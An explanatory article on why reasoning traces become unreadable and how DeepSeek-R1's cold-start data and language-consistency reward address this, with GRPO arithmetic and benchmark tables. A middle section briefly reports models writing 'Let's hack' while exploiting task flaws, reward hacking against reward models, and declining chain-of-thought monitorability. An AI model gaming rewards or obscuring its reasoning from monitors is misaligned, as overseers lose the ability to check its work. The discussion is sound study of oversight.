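# Language-consistency rewards and cold-start data as remedies for unreadable reasoning traces

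## Why reasoning traces become hard to read

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. It can run to thousands of words on a hard mathematics or programming problem. Developers train models to reason largely through reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, and this training often makes the traces less like ordinary prose. Some traces switch between languages partway through, while others use wording that people struggle to follow. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described two remedies that became standard. Cold-start data is a small set of readable traces that a model learns to imitate before reinforcement learning begins. A language-consistency reward raises the model's score when its trace stays in a target language, usually the language of the question.

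### Imitation and reward

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people can read reasoning traces because models pretrained on so much human writing tend to use the traces roughly as humans use language. Later training does not necessarily preserve this tendency.

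That later training comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example outputs and training raises the probability of every token in them, so a model trained on tidy English traces will tend to write tidy English traces. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

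In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends only on the final answer. For example, a checker might compare a number with the known solution or run the model's code against tests. Korbak and colleagues point out that the only pressure on the trace is then to help produce a correct answer. They compare the trace to a model's activations, the internal numbers that training also shapes only through their effect on the result. They also note that if developers train the answers to please human raters as well, the traces may change too, because the same weights produce both.

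### How GRPO works

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used, and many later experiments on trace drift use it as well. One round goes like this:

1. Take a question and sample a group of outputs from the model. Each output contains a trace and an answer.
2. Give each output a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
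3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each output's reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any one output can contribute to the change.

The advantage formula in step 3 is

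$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\{r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_G\})}{\text{std}(\{r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_G\})}$$

Here $G$ is the number of outputs in the group, $r_i$ is the reward for output $i$, and $A_i$ is that output's advantage. "Mean" and "std" are the average and standard deviation of all $G$ rewards. The objective also includes a penalty that slows the drift of the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, which is initially the starting model.

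Suppose the model writes 16 outputs and 4 of them are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, every difference from the mean is zero and the group provides no signal.

Suppose that two of the four correct traces switched to Chinese halfway through. They receive the same reward as the other two, and so the same advantage. The update makes each of these outputs more likely in full, including the Chinese passages. If such passages appear slightly more often in correct outputs than in wrong ones, they will become more common over thousands of updates. Wording that doesn't affect accuracy gets no consistent push in either direction, but if it drifts away from readable prose, nothing in the reward corrects it.

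### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is close to a pure case of this. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the company trained the model by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised examples first. The model earned one reward for accuracy and another for format, which required it to place its trace between a pair of markers. The format reward did not depend on the language or clarity of the text between the markers. The prompt also gave little instruction, because the developers wanted to see what the model would develop without it.

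The developers deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, they argue that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them may explore less and miss better strategies.

The researchers sampled 16 outputs for each question. They gave a small weight, 0.001, to the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and every 400 steps they replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. The Nature supplement says the replacement balanced stability against room to explore over a run of thousands of steps. Because the reference moved with the model, the penalty could slow the model's drift from its starting point but not limit how far it went, which left room for the traces to become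 less readable.

The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to a final score that DeepSeek-AI gave as 71.0% in its first report and 77.9% in the revised version. The traces also grew longer, and the model began to revisit earlier steps and try other approaches.

The same report lists poor readability and language mixing among the model's faults. Some responses combined several languages, and some lacked formatting to highlight the answer for users. The Nature supplement suggests that the mixing occurs because the base model's pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English. That would explain which two languages appear, but not why a model would switch between them more as training goes on. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies reinforcement learning with automatically checkable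 answers as the training stage that induces mixing in Chinese-English models.

### Three kinds of drift

"Hard to read" covers three different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Language mixing is the use of more than one natural language within a single trace. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages in their traces but tend to give the final answer in the language of the question, as one would expect if training scores only the answer. The study also found more mixing on harder material, for instance more on college mathematics than on elementary mathematics.

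In wholesale switching, the entire trace moves into the language that dominated pretraining, often English, when the question is in another language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls this "cross-lingual collapse" and attributes it to the greater success of traces in the dominant language, which a correctness-only reward then reinforces. One of its experiments trained OLMo 2, a small and heavily English model, on arithmetic problems in Japanese. Accuracy on Japanese test problems rose by 45 points to 52.6%, while the share of Japanese words in the model's output fell to 2.3% and that of English words rose to 97.0%. The English may be clear, but it is little use to someone who reads only Japanese. The switch does not always happen. Llama-3.2-3B still wrote 96.4% of its words in Japanese after the same training. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a larger study across models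 and languages, likewise warns that a conclusion from a single model or training language can mislead.

A trace can keep to one language and still be hard to follow because its wording is opaque. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the traces of leading models professionally. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find it harder and harder to understand AI"), relays his account of words such as "vantage", "disclaim" and "marinade", whose frequency rose sharply during training. Schoen estimates that these words mean something close to their usual English sense about a third of the time, and that otherwise he can't tell what they mean. This is one reader's impression, reported second-hand, but other reports describe similar things. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, cite OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra,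 which planned its moves in a set of puzzle games in an algebraic shorthand it had invented. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more ordinary cause, the pursuit of efficiency, and gives the condensed traces of GPT-OSS-120B as an example. It argues more generally that legibility today is mostly a by-product of training choices that developers made for other reasons.

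Jiao and colleagues indirectly measured how much opacity ordinary GRPO training produces. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on competition mathematics, then had it solve problems jointly with a frozen copy from before the training, with the two models alternating single reasoning steps. The pair kept 94.3% of the trained model's solo score, measured as the share of problems with at least one correct solution in four attempts. So the weaker copy could mostly continue from the trained model's steps. The researchers caution that a pair can succeed even if the weaker model can't follow the stronger one's reasoning, since the weaker model may correct errors or solve parts of the problem independently.

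Some token-level analyses attribute part of the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning to the tokens where the trained model's choices differ most from the base model's. If that is right, some of the odd wording helps the model reach correct answers, and training it back towards ordinary prose could reduce accuracy.

A legibility score does not always show which of the three faults a trace has. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) define legibility as whether a human can follow the reasoning, and have a language model grade it from 0 to 4. A trace gets a 2 if parts of it make no sense or if it mixes languages. A trace in the wrong language gets a 0, the same as gibberish.

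### Who needs a readable trace

Users are the most obvious readers of a reasoning trace. Emmons and colleagues assume that whoever asked the question will be the first to check the trace, so they require it to be in that person's language. A user may want to check a step or learn the method, and Jiao and colleagues note that users cannot learn from a trace that nobody can parse.

Developers read traces to find errors in the model and in their own tests. A trace can show that a model recalled a memorized answer instead of working it out, or that a bug in the testing software caused a failure. Korbak and colleagues list both among the problems that can distort an evaluation.

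People who oversee models that act on their own need to catch mistakes, unauthorised actions, and strategies that nobody approved, according to *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that one AI agent typically reviews another's actions together with the reasoning text in which it plans them. This works partly because models can be very open in their traces. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" while exploiting a flaw in a task.

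AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in its pre-release tests. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. It bases this on two indirect measures: how well models reason without a trace and how far they can control what their traces contain. Models could improve at both while every trace remained in flawless English.

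Some faults make a trace unreadable for only some of these readers. A user who reads only Japanese can't follow a trace written entirely in English, but an automated monitor can, and a developer can have it translated. Emmons and colleagues account for this by separately scoring coverage, meaning whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A trace in the wrong language can still get full marks for coverage if its translation contains all the steps. Translation helps much less with opaque wording, because no dictionary defines a model's private use of "marinade".

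### What each remedy could reach

A language-consistency reward measures how much of a trace is in the target language, so in principle it can reduce both language mixing and complete switches to another language. It does not discourage opaque wording, because a string of English words with no discernible meaning gets the same reward as a clear English explanation.

Cold-start data could in principle help with all three faults, since the example traces can show a single language, ordinary vocabulary and steps in an order that a person can follow. But the model stops imitating these traces before reinforcement learning starts. If the reward then depends only on correct answers, the wording can drift as freely as it did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though from a more readable starting point.

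## DeepSeek-R1: readable examples before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1 starts from the same base model as R1-Zero, but DeepSeek fine-tuned it on readable reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. The company made these traces mainly by taking correct solutions from R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read, and editing them for readability.

### How DeepSeek made the cold-start data

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes the procedure, which comes down to five operations:

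1. The developers gathered thousands of varied reasoning questions and sampled several traces for each from R1-Zero. They used a temperature of 1.0, a fairly high setting for randomness, which makes the attempts more varied.
2. They kept only traces that had a correct final answer and a readable format. For mathematics, a program compared expressions, so that two ways of writing the same answer both counted. Other rules discarded traces that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
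3. Human annotators rewrote traces in a natural, conversational style, in the first person.
4. A language model saw these rewrites as examples and rewrote more traces in the same style.
5. People checked the model's rewrites for quality and consistency.

The developers also prompted DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose chat model, to polish the reasoning. To deal with language mixing, they told it to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." Even after a filter for mixed languages, some traces could still need translating, such as one written entirely in English for a Chinese question.

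R1-Zero gave only a bare answer after its trace, so DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short solution for the user. The prompt required this solution to stay faithful to the given thought process and add no new reasoning steps or conclusions. DeepSeek describes no such rule for rewriting the trace itself, where the safeguard was the human check. A human or machine editor could therefore remove a dead end or add a missing link between two steps, and the trace would still arrive at the right answer.

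For programming, the developers also collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. The sites' original tests were not public, so an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. The developers discarded tests that known correct submissions failed and kept test sets that caught known incorrect ones. For very simple sums, such as 1 + 2, DeepSeek-V3 wrote short traces from scratch after seeing an example.

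### A style chosen for users

The Nature supplement describes the motive for these changes as "primarily product-driven". The developers believed that users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning resembles a person's first-person thoughts. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 writes "I" more often. The developers also wanted the reasoning to stay in one language, because mixing languages disrupts comprehension and leaves users less satisfied.

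The company's first report, *DeepSeek-R1*, also gave technical reasons. Fine-tuning first would avoid an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning, and a well-designed pattern for the traces seemed to improve performance. Neither account of the cold start mentions helping readers catch the model's mistakes. This matters for judging the result, because a trace can be pleasant to read but useless for checking the model's work.

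The developers acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that the first-person style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects heuristics DeepSeek engineered rather than human-like intelligence the model acquired. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reports that the company toned down its descriptions of the model as human-like after comments from the journal's reviewers.

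A mathematics trace that DeepSeek published from R1's later training data shows how such trust could be misplaced. The problem is to find the one whole number *n* that makes a certain minimum length an integer. The trace first treats the length as a path made of *n* straight pieces. The shortest such path is a straight line, which would give the formula at once, but the trace abandons this approach and derives the same formula by calculus. Next comes a comment that the result seems too simple and that the steps need checking. The trace then lists five steps already taken and concludes that the result seems correct, without working through any of them again. A reader could mistake this list for a real check of the derivation, although the answer, 12, is correct and the trace does test that value properly at the end.

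It is also hard to know where such a passage comes from. R1-Zero's use of reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", grew five- to sevenfold during reinforcement learning, before anyone rewrote its traces. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and became common only after about step 8,000. So a "wait" in R1's trace may come from a habit that accompanied correct answers, or from an editor's idea of how a person thinks aloud. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that peer review clarified how DeepSeek trained its models, but that how they solve problems remains unclear.

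### Filtering 600,000 later traces

The cold-start set was the first round of readable examples. After fine-tuning on it, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning, adding a reward for keeping to one language to the reward for accuracy. It then used the resulting model to produce a far larger training set through rejection sampling, generating several responses to each question and keeping only correct ones.

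DeepSeek also filtered these responses for form, because the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". It removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning samples. The model that wrote the responses had already been trained on readable examples and then with a language reward, but its traces were still not reliably readable.

This kind of filter relies on visible features such as long paragraphs and stray code. These do make a trace tiring to read, but a trace in short English paragraphs can still skip an essential step or use words in ways readers wouldn't recognize. The filter may also have changed which solutions the model learned from. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, discussed above, found more mixing on harder material. If that was true here, the filter would have removed a larger share of solutions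 to hard problems, although sampling several responses per question made it more likely that each problem kept at least one solution.

The Nature supplement lists 395,285 mathematics samples and 211,129 code samples in the final data, together about 97% of the reasoning data. Science and logic make up the rest. The samples are long, averaging about 6,100 tokens for mathematics and about 7,400 for code, and DeepSeek does not report that people read each one.

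DeepSeek added roughly 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing, translation and factual questions. For some of them, it had DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, write a possible chain of thought. The developers asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone, no technical formatting, and an opening that considers who the user is and what they need. Annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy. DeepSeek calls these chains of thought "artificial reasoning traces" and found that they helped the model interpret requests more precisely.

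### The checkpoints between R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek evaluated three intermediate versions of R1, which it named Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. They are easy to misread as one model getting steadily better, but the training restarted partway through:

- **Dev1** is the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, after fine-tuning on the cold-start data.
- **Dev2** is Dev1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with the language reward included.
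- **Dev3** is the base model again, fine-tuned on the roughly 800,000 later samples, most of which came from the model that the first round of reinforcement learning produced.
- **R1** is Dev3 after a second round of reinforcement learning, which covered general requests as well as reasoning problems.

Dev1 and Dev2 influenced R1 only through text, since none of their weight changes carried over. The cold-start traces were used to train Dev1, further training turned Dev1 into Dev2, and Dev2 generated the 600,000 traces used to train Dev3. The filter on those 600,000 traces may therefore have influenced R1's writing more directly than the few thousand cold-start traces did.

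In the second round of reinforcement learning, the reward also depended partly on the traces. DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored harmlessness on the whole response, including the trace.

The table gives percentage scores at each stage on five benchmarks. CNMO 2024 is a Chinese high-school mathematics competition like AIME. GPQA Diamond contains doctoral-level science questions, LiveCodeBench contains competition programming problems, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its output.

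| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

### Why Dev1 scored lower on mathematics

Dev1 scored 18.9 points below R1-Zero on AIME and 30.1 points below it on CNMO. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the limited size of the cold-start set. DeepSeek made two or three passes through the set, with 128 examples per update. If the set held 5,000 examples (the company says only "thousands"), three passes would have taken fewer than 120 updates, whereas R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran for thousands of steps.

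Dev1 was trained from the base model, not from R1-Zero, so calling the difference a "fall" is slightly misleading. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training, and Dev1 scored more than 43 points higher after training on a few thousand edited traces. Dev1 trails R1-Zero at least partly because it had not yet been through any reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had been through a long run of it.

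The programming scores are harder to explain by a general shortage of data. On LiveCodeBench, Dev1 beat R1-Zero by 7.5 points. The Nature supplement shows that scores rose from 58.8% to 73.3% on medium problems and from 17.1% to 23.2% on hard ones. Badly formatted programs can't be the main reason for R1-Zero's lower score, since it solved 98% of the easy problems, where bad formatting would also have lost it marks. The competition problems in the cold-start data could have helped Dev1 here.

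The R1-Zero column may also be inconsistent. When DeepSeek revised R1-Zero's AIME score upwards, it also raised the GPQA score from 73.3 to 75.8 but left the LiveCodeBench score at 50.0. If the higher scores come from a later version of the model or a different test run, the programming comparison with Dev1 is less direct than it appears in the table.

The style of the examples may also explain Dev1's weaker mathematics. *Weasel* (2026), a study of models that operate websites, found that fine-tuning a reasoning model on traces from a different model or from annotators can destabilise training and sometimes leave the model worse than before. Its remedy was to replace those traces with ones in the model's own style. Something similar could have held Dev1 back, since its examples were R1-Zero's solutions in a style that people had designed. The parallel is loose, though, because the models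 in that study already had their own way of reasoning, whereas DeepSeek began with a base model that had not been trained to reason. Dev1 also improved greatly on that base model.

### What the later scores can and can't separate

The AIME score recovered, with Dev3 matching R1-Zero and the finished R1 slightly exceeding it. The CNMO and GPQA scores did not recover, and R1 ended 9.3 points below R1-Zero on CNMO and 4.3 points below on GPQA. Making the reasoning readable may have contributed to these gaps, but DeepSeek also changed several other things.

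Dev2 is the version to compare with R1-Zero, as both had just finished reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They differed in at least four ways:

- Dev2 began from the cold-start data, while R1-Zero began from the bare base model.
- Dev2 had the language reward.
- DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero outputs of up to 65,536 tokens late in training, but limited the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 to 32,768.
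- R1-Zero had more training. It took about 101,000 GPU hours, against 41,000 for all of R1's training.

Any of these could explain why Dev2 scored 14.2 points lower on CNMO. The output limit is a plausible cause because a model may benefit from practice with very long attempts at hard competition problems. A cleaner test would run the same reinforcement learning from both starting points, with the same rewards, length limit and number of steps. DeepSeek tested the language reward separately, but on a much smaller model.

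Later differences are no easier to attribute to a single change. Dev3 combined a restart from the base model, about 800,000 new samples, a readability filter and a large share of non-reasoning data. R1 then added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The AIME score rose from 74.0 to 79.8 over these two stages, which shows that filtering traces for readability is compatible with strong mathematics. The filter may still have caused a loss that the extra data and training hid.

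R1's AIME lead over R1-Zero is also small. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per question, which removes most of the luck in individual samples, but the set has only 30 problems, so 1.9 points is about half a problem. R1 had compared much better in the first report, where it led by 8.8 points on AIME and trailed by only 1.8 on GPQA. DeepSeek wrote then that cold-start data designed with human priors gave better performance than R1-Zero. The revised scores support that claim for programming and instruction following but are mixed at best for mathematics and science.

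The pattern is clearest on IF-Eval. The base model scored 58.6%, and R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning without examples, scored 46.6%. Dev1 reached 71.7%. The first round of reinforcement learning then added only 0.3 points on IF-Eval, but 15 on AIME. So the supervised examples probably accounted for most of the early improvement in following instructions, and reinforcement learning for most of the further improvement in mathematics. DeepSeek links the later gains on IF-Eval to instruction-following data in the final stages.

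No row in the table measures how readable the traces are. IF-Eval measures how well the model follows formatting requests. DeepSeek also used two benchmarks in which another model judges responses, but it gave the judge only the final summary, to avoid a bias towards long answers. The company reported in some detail how each stage affected accuracy. Readability was the reason for the cold start, but the evidence of how it changed at each stage is mainly the developers' own impressions and a few sample traces.

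### What a rewritten trace teaches

Dev1 learned to imitate an edited version of R1-Zero's reasoning. Whether this matters depends on how much the editing changed. If DeepSeek-V3 faithfully translated reasoning that R1-Zero wrote in Chinese, the English trace contains the same steps, and a model can learn the method from it. But if the editor dropped a failed attempt that had suggested the successful one, the trace no longer records how R1-Zero found the solution, even though it still looks complete.

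The rise from 15.6% to 59.0% on AIME shows that the data affected more than tone, but a few thousand traces did not necessarily teach the base model mathematics. DeepSeek notes that the pretraining data contained much mathematics and code, including reasoning traces, so the examples may largely have prompted the model to use methods found in that data.

Other work suggests that a student model doesn't need the original path to an answer. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) cut contiguous segments out of existing traces and found that models could learn more effectively from the remainder, even with fewer traces. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that cleaner reasoning, reconstructed with the answer already known, could train models better than R1's traces, which include backtracking and dead ends. *TraceForge* (2026) kept a teacher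 model's answers but replaced its traces with new ones in the style of the student's model family. In some settings the student learned more from the replacements, though the study did not isolate the effect of style from other differences between its methods.

These results suggest that traces can be made more readable without becoming worse training data. They are less reassuring about whether the student's traces will reflect how it reaches its answers. In *Weasel*, the model was given the expert's action, wrote a plausible rationale for it, and then trained on both. This is a sensible way to teach a model which actions to take, but it also gives the model practice in justifying choices that someone else has already made. R1's cold-start data were less extreme because they began with traces that had led to the answers. However, each trace was rewritten after the answer was known, and no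 published rule prohibited changing the steps.

DeepSeek concedes that rewriting R1-Zero's raw reasoning for human readers may have lost something, because that reasoning may have potential beyond the limits of current human priors. R1-Zero's lead on CNMO is consistent with such a loss, but its longer outputs and longer training could also explain the lead. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of the base model on the same questions and answers, one with R1-Zero's raw traces and the other with the edited ones, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. Comparing their accuracy would show whether the editing removed useful reasoning. To learn whether the edited traces still guide the answer, researchers would also have to change a trace and check whether the answer changes, as later experiments with varying numbers of seed traces do on small puzzles.

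## DeepSeek-R1: a reward for staying in one language

The cold-start data gave R1 a readable starting point, but its traces still mixed languages during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this happened particularly when the training questions came in several languages. DeepSeek responded by adding a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, and used it in both rounds of reinforcement learning.

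### The formula and its place in training

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words in the trace}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

The reward runs from 0 to 1. If a model writes a 2,000-word trace for an English question and 1,900 of those words are English, the reward is 0.95. The language of the final answer does not affect the reward.

In the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward, for reasoning and non-reasoning questions alike. For a mathematics problem, the total was

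$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

For the second round, which also trained the model on general requests, DeepSeek wrote the reward for a batch of questions as

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

The reasoning part is the sum of the accuracy and format rewards, and applies to problems a program can check. The general part applies to requests such as writing tasks, and combines a format reward with a score from a reward model, which is trained to predict human judgements of a response. DeepSeek used the general requests and the reward model only in the last 400 of this round's 1,700 steps, because longer training against a reward model could lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but performance on the real task falls.

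None of these terms is weighted, so on a mathematics problem a trace written entirely in the wrong language loses one point, the same as a wrong answer. On general requests the effect is harder to judge, because it depends on how much the reward model's scores vary among outputs for the same request. The Nature supplement plots one run in which these scores lie between about 3 and 5. If two outputs differ by a whole point in helpfulness, a few foreign words in one of them will hardly matter.

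A word count is a crude measure of readability, but it takes little compute and is hard to game. DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models for reasoning problems because it found them prone to reward hacking in long training runs, and a model that graded traces for clarity would carry the same risk. That would be a sensible reason for counting words instead, though DeepSeek doesn't give it.

### A worked example

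The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose the model writes four outputs for one English question. All four follow the required format, two have the right answer, and two have traces in which only 60% of the words are English. The last two columns give each output's advantage in GRPO, with and without the language reward.

| Output | Accuracy | Format | Language | Total | Advantage | Advantage without language reward |
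|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all English | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Correct, mixed | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, all English | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.56 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, mixed | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −1.30 | −1.00 |

The mean total is 2.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.54. The correct mixed output therefore has an advantage of (2.6 − 2.3) / 0.54, or about 0.56.

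Training still reinforces the correct mixed trace, including its Chinese passages, because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an output. But it reinforces the correct English trace more than twice as strongly, so English traces should become more common over many updates. The reward also reduces the penalty for a wrong answer in English, from −1.00 to −0.56.

The result depends heavily on the rest of the group. In R1's training, the model writes 16 outputs for each question. On a hard question, the only correct output might have the mixed trace, while the other 15 are wrong and entirely in English. The correct output's advantage is then 3.87, the same as if its trace had been all English. Mixing languages brings its reward closer to the others', but because those 15 are tied, the standard deviation shrinks in the same proportion and the two effects cancel. On an easy question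 with 15 correct English outputs and one correct mixed output, the mixed output's advantage is −3.87.

So training can strongly reinforce a mixture of languages on a hard question and discourage the same mixture just as strongly on an easy one. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found more mixing on harder material, which suggests that the reward may have the least effect where there is the most mixing to correct, although real groups are less tidy than these examples.

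The language reward also affects groups in which every answer is wrong. With only the accuracy and format rewards, 16 wrong but well-formatted outputs would provide no training signal. Adding the language reward provides a signal about language only, so the update makes the wrong English traces more likely and the wrong mixed-language traces less likely.

### When tiny differences become large

Suppose instead that all four outputs are correct and that their traces are 98%, 100%, 99% and 97% English. The totals are 2.98, 3.00, 2.99 and 2.97, with a standard deviation of about 0.011. Dividing each total's difference from the mean by such a small number gives advantages of about −0.45, 1.34, 0.45 and −1.34.

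Training now pushes the correct trace with 97% English words down slightly more than the wrong, heavily mixed trace in the table. In a 3,000-word trace, the other 3% is 90 words, which might be a stray Chinese paragraph or just names and borrowed terms that no reader would mind.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions whose outputs all score nearly the same. With accuracy rewards, which the paper discusses, this happens on questions that are very easy or very hard. A language reward that varies continuously makes the problem worse, because it turns exact ties, which would have no effect, into near ties, which affect training as much as larger differences in score do.

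They fix this by subtracting the mean and leaving out the division. The four advantages then become −0.005, 0.015, 0.005 and −0.015, so a small difference in language stays small. Those in the table become 0.7, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.7. DeepSeek later adopted this form of the advantage in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which also kept a language-consistency reward.

Another difficulty is that staying in one language is usually easier to learn than solving hard mathematics. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with several rewards often concentrates on the easiest one, whatever weights the developers choose. Granting the easy reward only when the output also earned the hard one worked better than changing the weights. They tested this rule on limits to response length, not on language, but it would be simple to apply here. In the table, the two wrong outputs would lose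 their language reward and each total 1.0. A wrong answer would no longer get a milder penalty for being in English, and a group with only wrong answers would again provide no signal. The rule would not help with the four correct traces above, which would all still receive their language rewards.

The main proposal in *GDPO* is to normalise each reward separately within the group before adding them up, to preserve distinctions that a simple sum loses. With DeepSeek's rewards, a correct answer reached entirely in Chinese and a wrong answer reached entirely in English both total 2.0 on an English question, so they get the same advantage. But separate normalisation would work badly for a word-share reward, because it would magnify tiny language differences in every group instead of only in near ties. Suppose that, in a group of four, the traces with 98% and 100% English words are correct and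 the other two are wrong. Separate normalisation would give the 98% trace less than a quarter of the advantage of the 100% trace, while ordinary GRPO would give them almost equal advantages.

### DeepSeek's test of the reward

The scores for R1's training stages can't isolate the effect of the language reward. DeepSeek tested the reward separately by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model about a hundredth the size of R1, once with it and once without.

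The reward kept the traces' language consistency stable throughout training, whereas consistency declined steadily without it. DeepSeek describes performance as comparable on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, and slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. It accepted that loss because, in its view, the reward matches human preferences and makes the output more readable.

DeepSeek plots the results over 5,000 training steps but gives no figures in the text. The language-consistency scale runs from 0.86 to 1.00, so even the model trained without the reward kept roughly six words in seven in the target language. The LiveCodeBench scale runs from 38% to 50%, which covers both the gains from training and the gap between the two runs. The coding loss must therefore be well under 12 points, and judging by the plot, "slight" is a fair description. The AIME scale is wider, from 45% to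 62.5%, and the test has so few problems that a difference of a point or two would be hard to tell from chance.

Without the language-consistency reward, imitating single-language reasoning traces was evidently not enough to keep the model in one language once it was rewarded for correct answers. DeepSeek says that the model in this test used the same cold-start data as R1, but elsewhere it describes the released model of that name as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, fine-tuned on the roughly 800,000 later samples. DeepSeek had filtered the reasoning traces in both sets to remove mixed languages.

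As evidence for the reward, the test has clear limits:

- **One small model.** A 7-billion-parameter model may respond differently from R1, which has 671 billion. A larger model might lose less by staying in one language, or it might have more to gain from switching.
- **Two benchmarks.** DeepSeek doesn't report how the reward affected science questions, writing or questions in other languages.
- **One run of each kind.** The plots show a single curve with the reward and a single curve without it, so they can't show how much the coding gap would vary between repeated runs.
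- **No measure of readability.** The consistency plot shows the language reward itself, the same quantity that the training increased. DeepSeek did not report asking people whether they could follow the traces better or find more errors in them.

The most important gap is the lack of a readability measure. Models usually improve at what they are rewarded for, so the useful finding is that this one became more consistent in its language without losing much accuracy. That doesn't show whether its traces became easier to read. An average of 86% could mean that one trace in seven was entirely in the wrong language, or that every trace contained scattered foreign words. Someone who knows only English would be unable to read some traces in the first case, and slightly inconvenienced by all of them in the second.

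### What a word count leaves out

The reward does not encourage a model to explain its reasoning. An output earns the full 3.0 points on a mathematics problem if its answer is right, its markers are in place and every word of its trace is English, even if the trace makes no sense.

The count also gives every word equal weight. Suppose a 3,000-word English trace switches to Chinese for 50 words, and those words contain the step on which the whole solution depends. Its language reward is still 0.98. Another trace of the same length might use 150 Chinese words for well-known theorems and place names, all easy to look up, and receive only 0.95, even though an English reader could follow it more easily.

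A foreign term is sometimes the right one. A historian writing in English about Chinese administration may need a Chinese title with no exact equivalent, and a trace that uses it correctly loses a little reward. The loss is negligible when the outputs differ in accuracy, but when they are nearly tied it can decide the direction of the update, so a model could learn to replace a precise term with a vague English one.

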